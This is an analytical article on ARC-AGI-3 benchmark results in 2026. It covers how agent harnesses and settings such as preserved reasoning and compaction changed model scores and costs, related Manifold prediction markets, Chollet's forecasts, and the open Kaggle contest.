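ARC Prize had some evidence for this worry. Researchers built harnesses while looking at only three public games, and ARC Prize then tried these on the rest of the public set. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, which let the model write Python code to search its own history. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, which evidently helped with only some kinds of games. According to a blog post discussed on Manifold, Opus 4.6 scored around 80% on the public games with what one trader called a fairly trivial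 harness. Its official score on the hidden games at the time was half a percent.

OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026. One setting keeps the model's reasoning from earlier moves. The other, called compaction, condenses a long conversation so that it fits in the model's working memory. On one public game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the official test, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings on. If scores on the semi-private games had also tripled, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would have become about 23%, still well short of 50%.

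Five weeks later, ARC Prize published Astra's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
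| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, though it had raised the cost of o3-preview's. A model that reasons more about each move finishes the game in fewer moves, so ARC Prize pays for fewer calls to it. Even the cheapest run in the table cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $20 per game, including the attendance fee and the $5 bonus for solving a game.

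The 37-point gap between Astra's best scores may also overstate the difference in ability. A model that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Astra could plausibly have used that many extra actions by forgetting why it had made earlier moves and repeating some of them. It may instead have failed some levels outright, and the overall score is consistent with either explanation.

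ARC Prize's original objection applies poorly to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no strategies for these games and were built for long tasks in general. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they had with chain-of-thought reasoning. momom2 expected the benchmark to become "pretty trivial" once companies trained models to build their own harness at the start of a task, and the shorthand Astra invented is a step in that direction.

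The Standard harness is still better for comparing companies, since it treats every model the same way and everything a model carries forward is readable. The 99.9% figure seems more relevant to whether AI can play these games as efficiently as people, because human players also remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

### Did Astra match people?

The choice of harness made no difference to the two markets on a score of 50%, because Astra passed 50% with both harnesses. But it matters a great deal for Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which asks whether any model will score at or above the human baseline "as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". In a copy of the market page dated 1 May, the probability was 16%, with 75 traders.

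Several traders had been confident that it wouldn't happen, and one gave it less than a 1% chance. The trader bens offered Ṁ5,000 on NO at 60% and at 66%. Another expected AI to complete nearly all the games by the end of 2026, but so inefficiently that it would score between 4% and 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored above 25% in July.

Some of this confidence came from the original rules, under which a model had to match the second-best player on every level to score 100%. After the April change, a trader who had sold Ṁ770 of NO shares still thought NO was likely, but was no longer sure what probability to give it.

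The market's outcome now depends on how its creator reads the rules. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, so a strict reading would still give NO. But the benchmark's creators wrote that Astra "surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency" and that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The 96% figure almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter runs, since a model that efficient could hardly score 62.7%. The phrase "as evaluated by the creators" gives their statement weight, and YES seems the better reading. At the May price, YES would have a surprisal of 2.6 bits, against 0.3 for NO. No record of a resolution seems to survive, and another model could still settle the question by scoring 100% before the end of the year.

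### How long did Chollet expect it to last?

Chollet seems to have given no date for when AI would beat ARC-AGI-3, but he expected the laboratories to target it. A forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quotes him telling *Fast Company* that companies had trained for ARC-AGI-2 by trying to guess every possible task in advance. "I expect the same will happen with ARC-3," he said, but he thought it would be harder and more expensive.

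If by "harder" he meant slower to solve, he was wrong. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 84.6% eleven months after its release. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 started lower and reached 99.9% in a little over five months, on the more generous harness. He may have been right about the expense, but the companies have not published what they spent on training for ARC-AGI-3, if they trained for it at all.

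According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet also told *Fast Company* that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if companies can raise the score by guessing tasks in advance, a rapid rise might show only that they have done so. This is less likely than it was for the grid puzzles, since the hidden games do not resemble the public ones. By Chollet's standard, the rise between July and September should count as progress.

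In a comment to Sherwood News for *The toughest AI benchmark just got a whole lot tougher*, he said his team was already working on ARC-AGI-4 and ARC-AGI-5 and would release a new benchmark every year. He named three topics under consideration: continual learning, open-endedness and autonomous invention. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both came out in late March, so a yearly schedule would put ARC-AGI-4 around March 2027, about six months away. Until then, the leading model has almost no room to improve on the more generous harness for ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize had called the only unsaturated benchmark of its kind when it came out.

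### The contest is still open

ARC Prize (2026) launched a contest on ARC-AGI-3 together with the benchmark, as part of a $2 million programme that also covers ARC-AGI-2. Entrants build agents that play the games on Kaggle, under the usual open-source rule. The contest closes on 2 November, like the one on ARC-AGI-2, so there is no result yet. Commercial models can't enter, so Astra's scores are of little use in predicting the result.

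The nearest precedent is a preview contest held in summer 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, which mapped the states it had already reached, scored 6.71%. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a win by chance. Both scored higher than every frontier model did at the launch the following March, although on different games. ARC Prize has since screened its games against random play and penalised wasted actions, so the same approach would probably do worse now.

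The contest could also affect Manifold's market on whether anyone will claim the grand prize before 2027. The market's criteria also accept 85% on an official successor to ARC-AGI-2, which ARC-AGI-3 arguably is. To meet the criteria that way, a small open agent would have to come close to human efficiency on games that only a few partners have seen.
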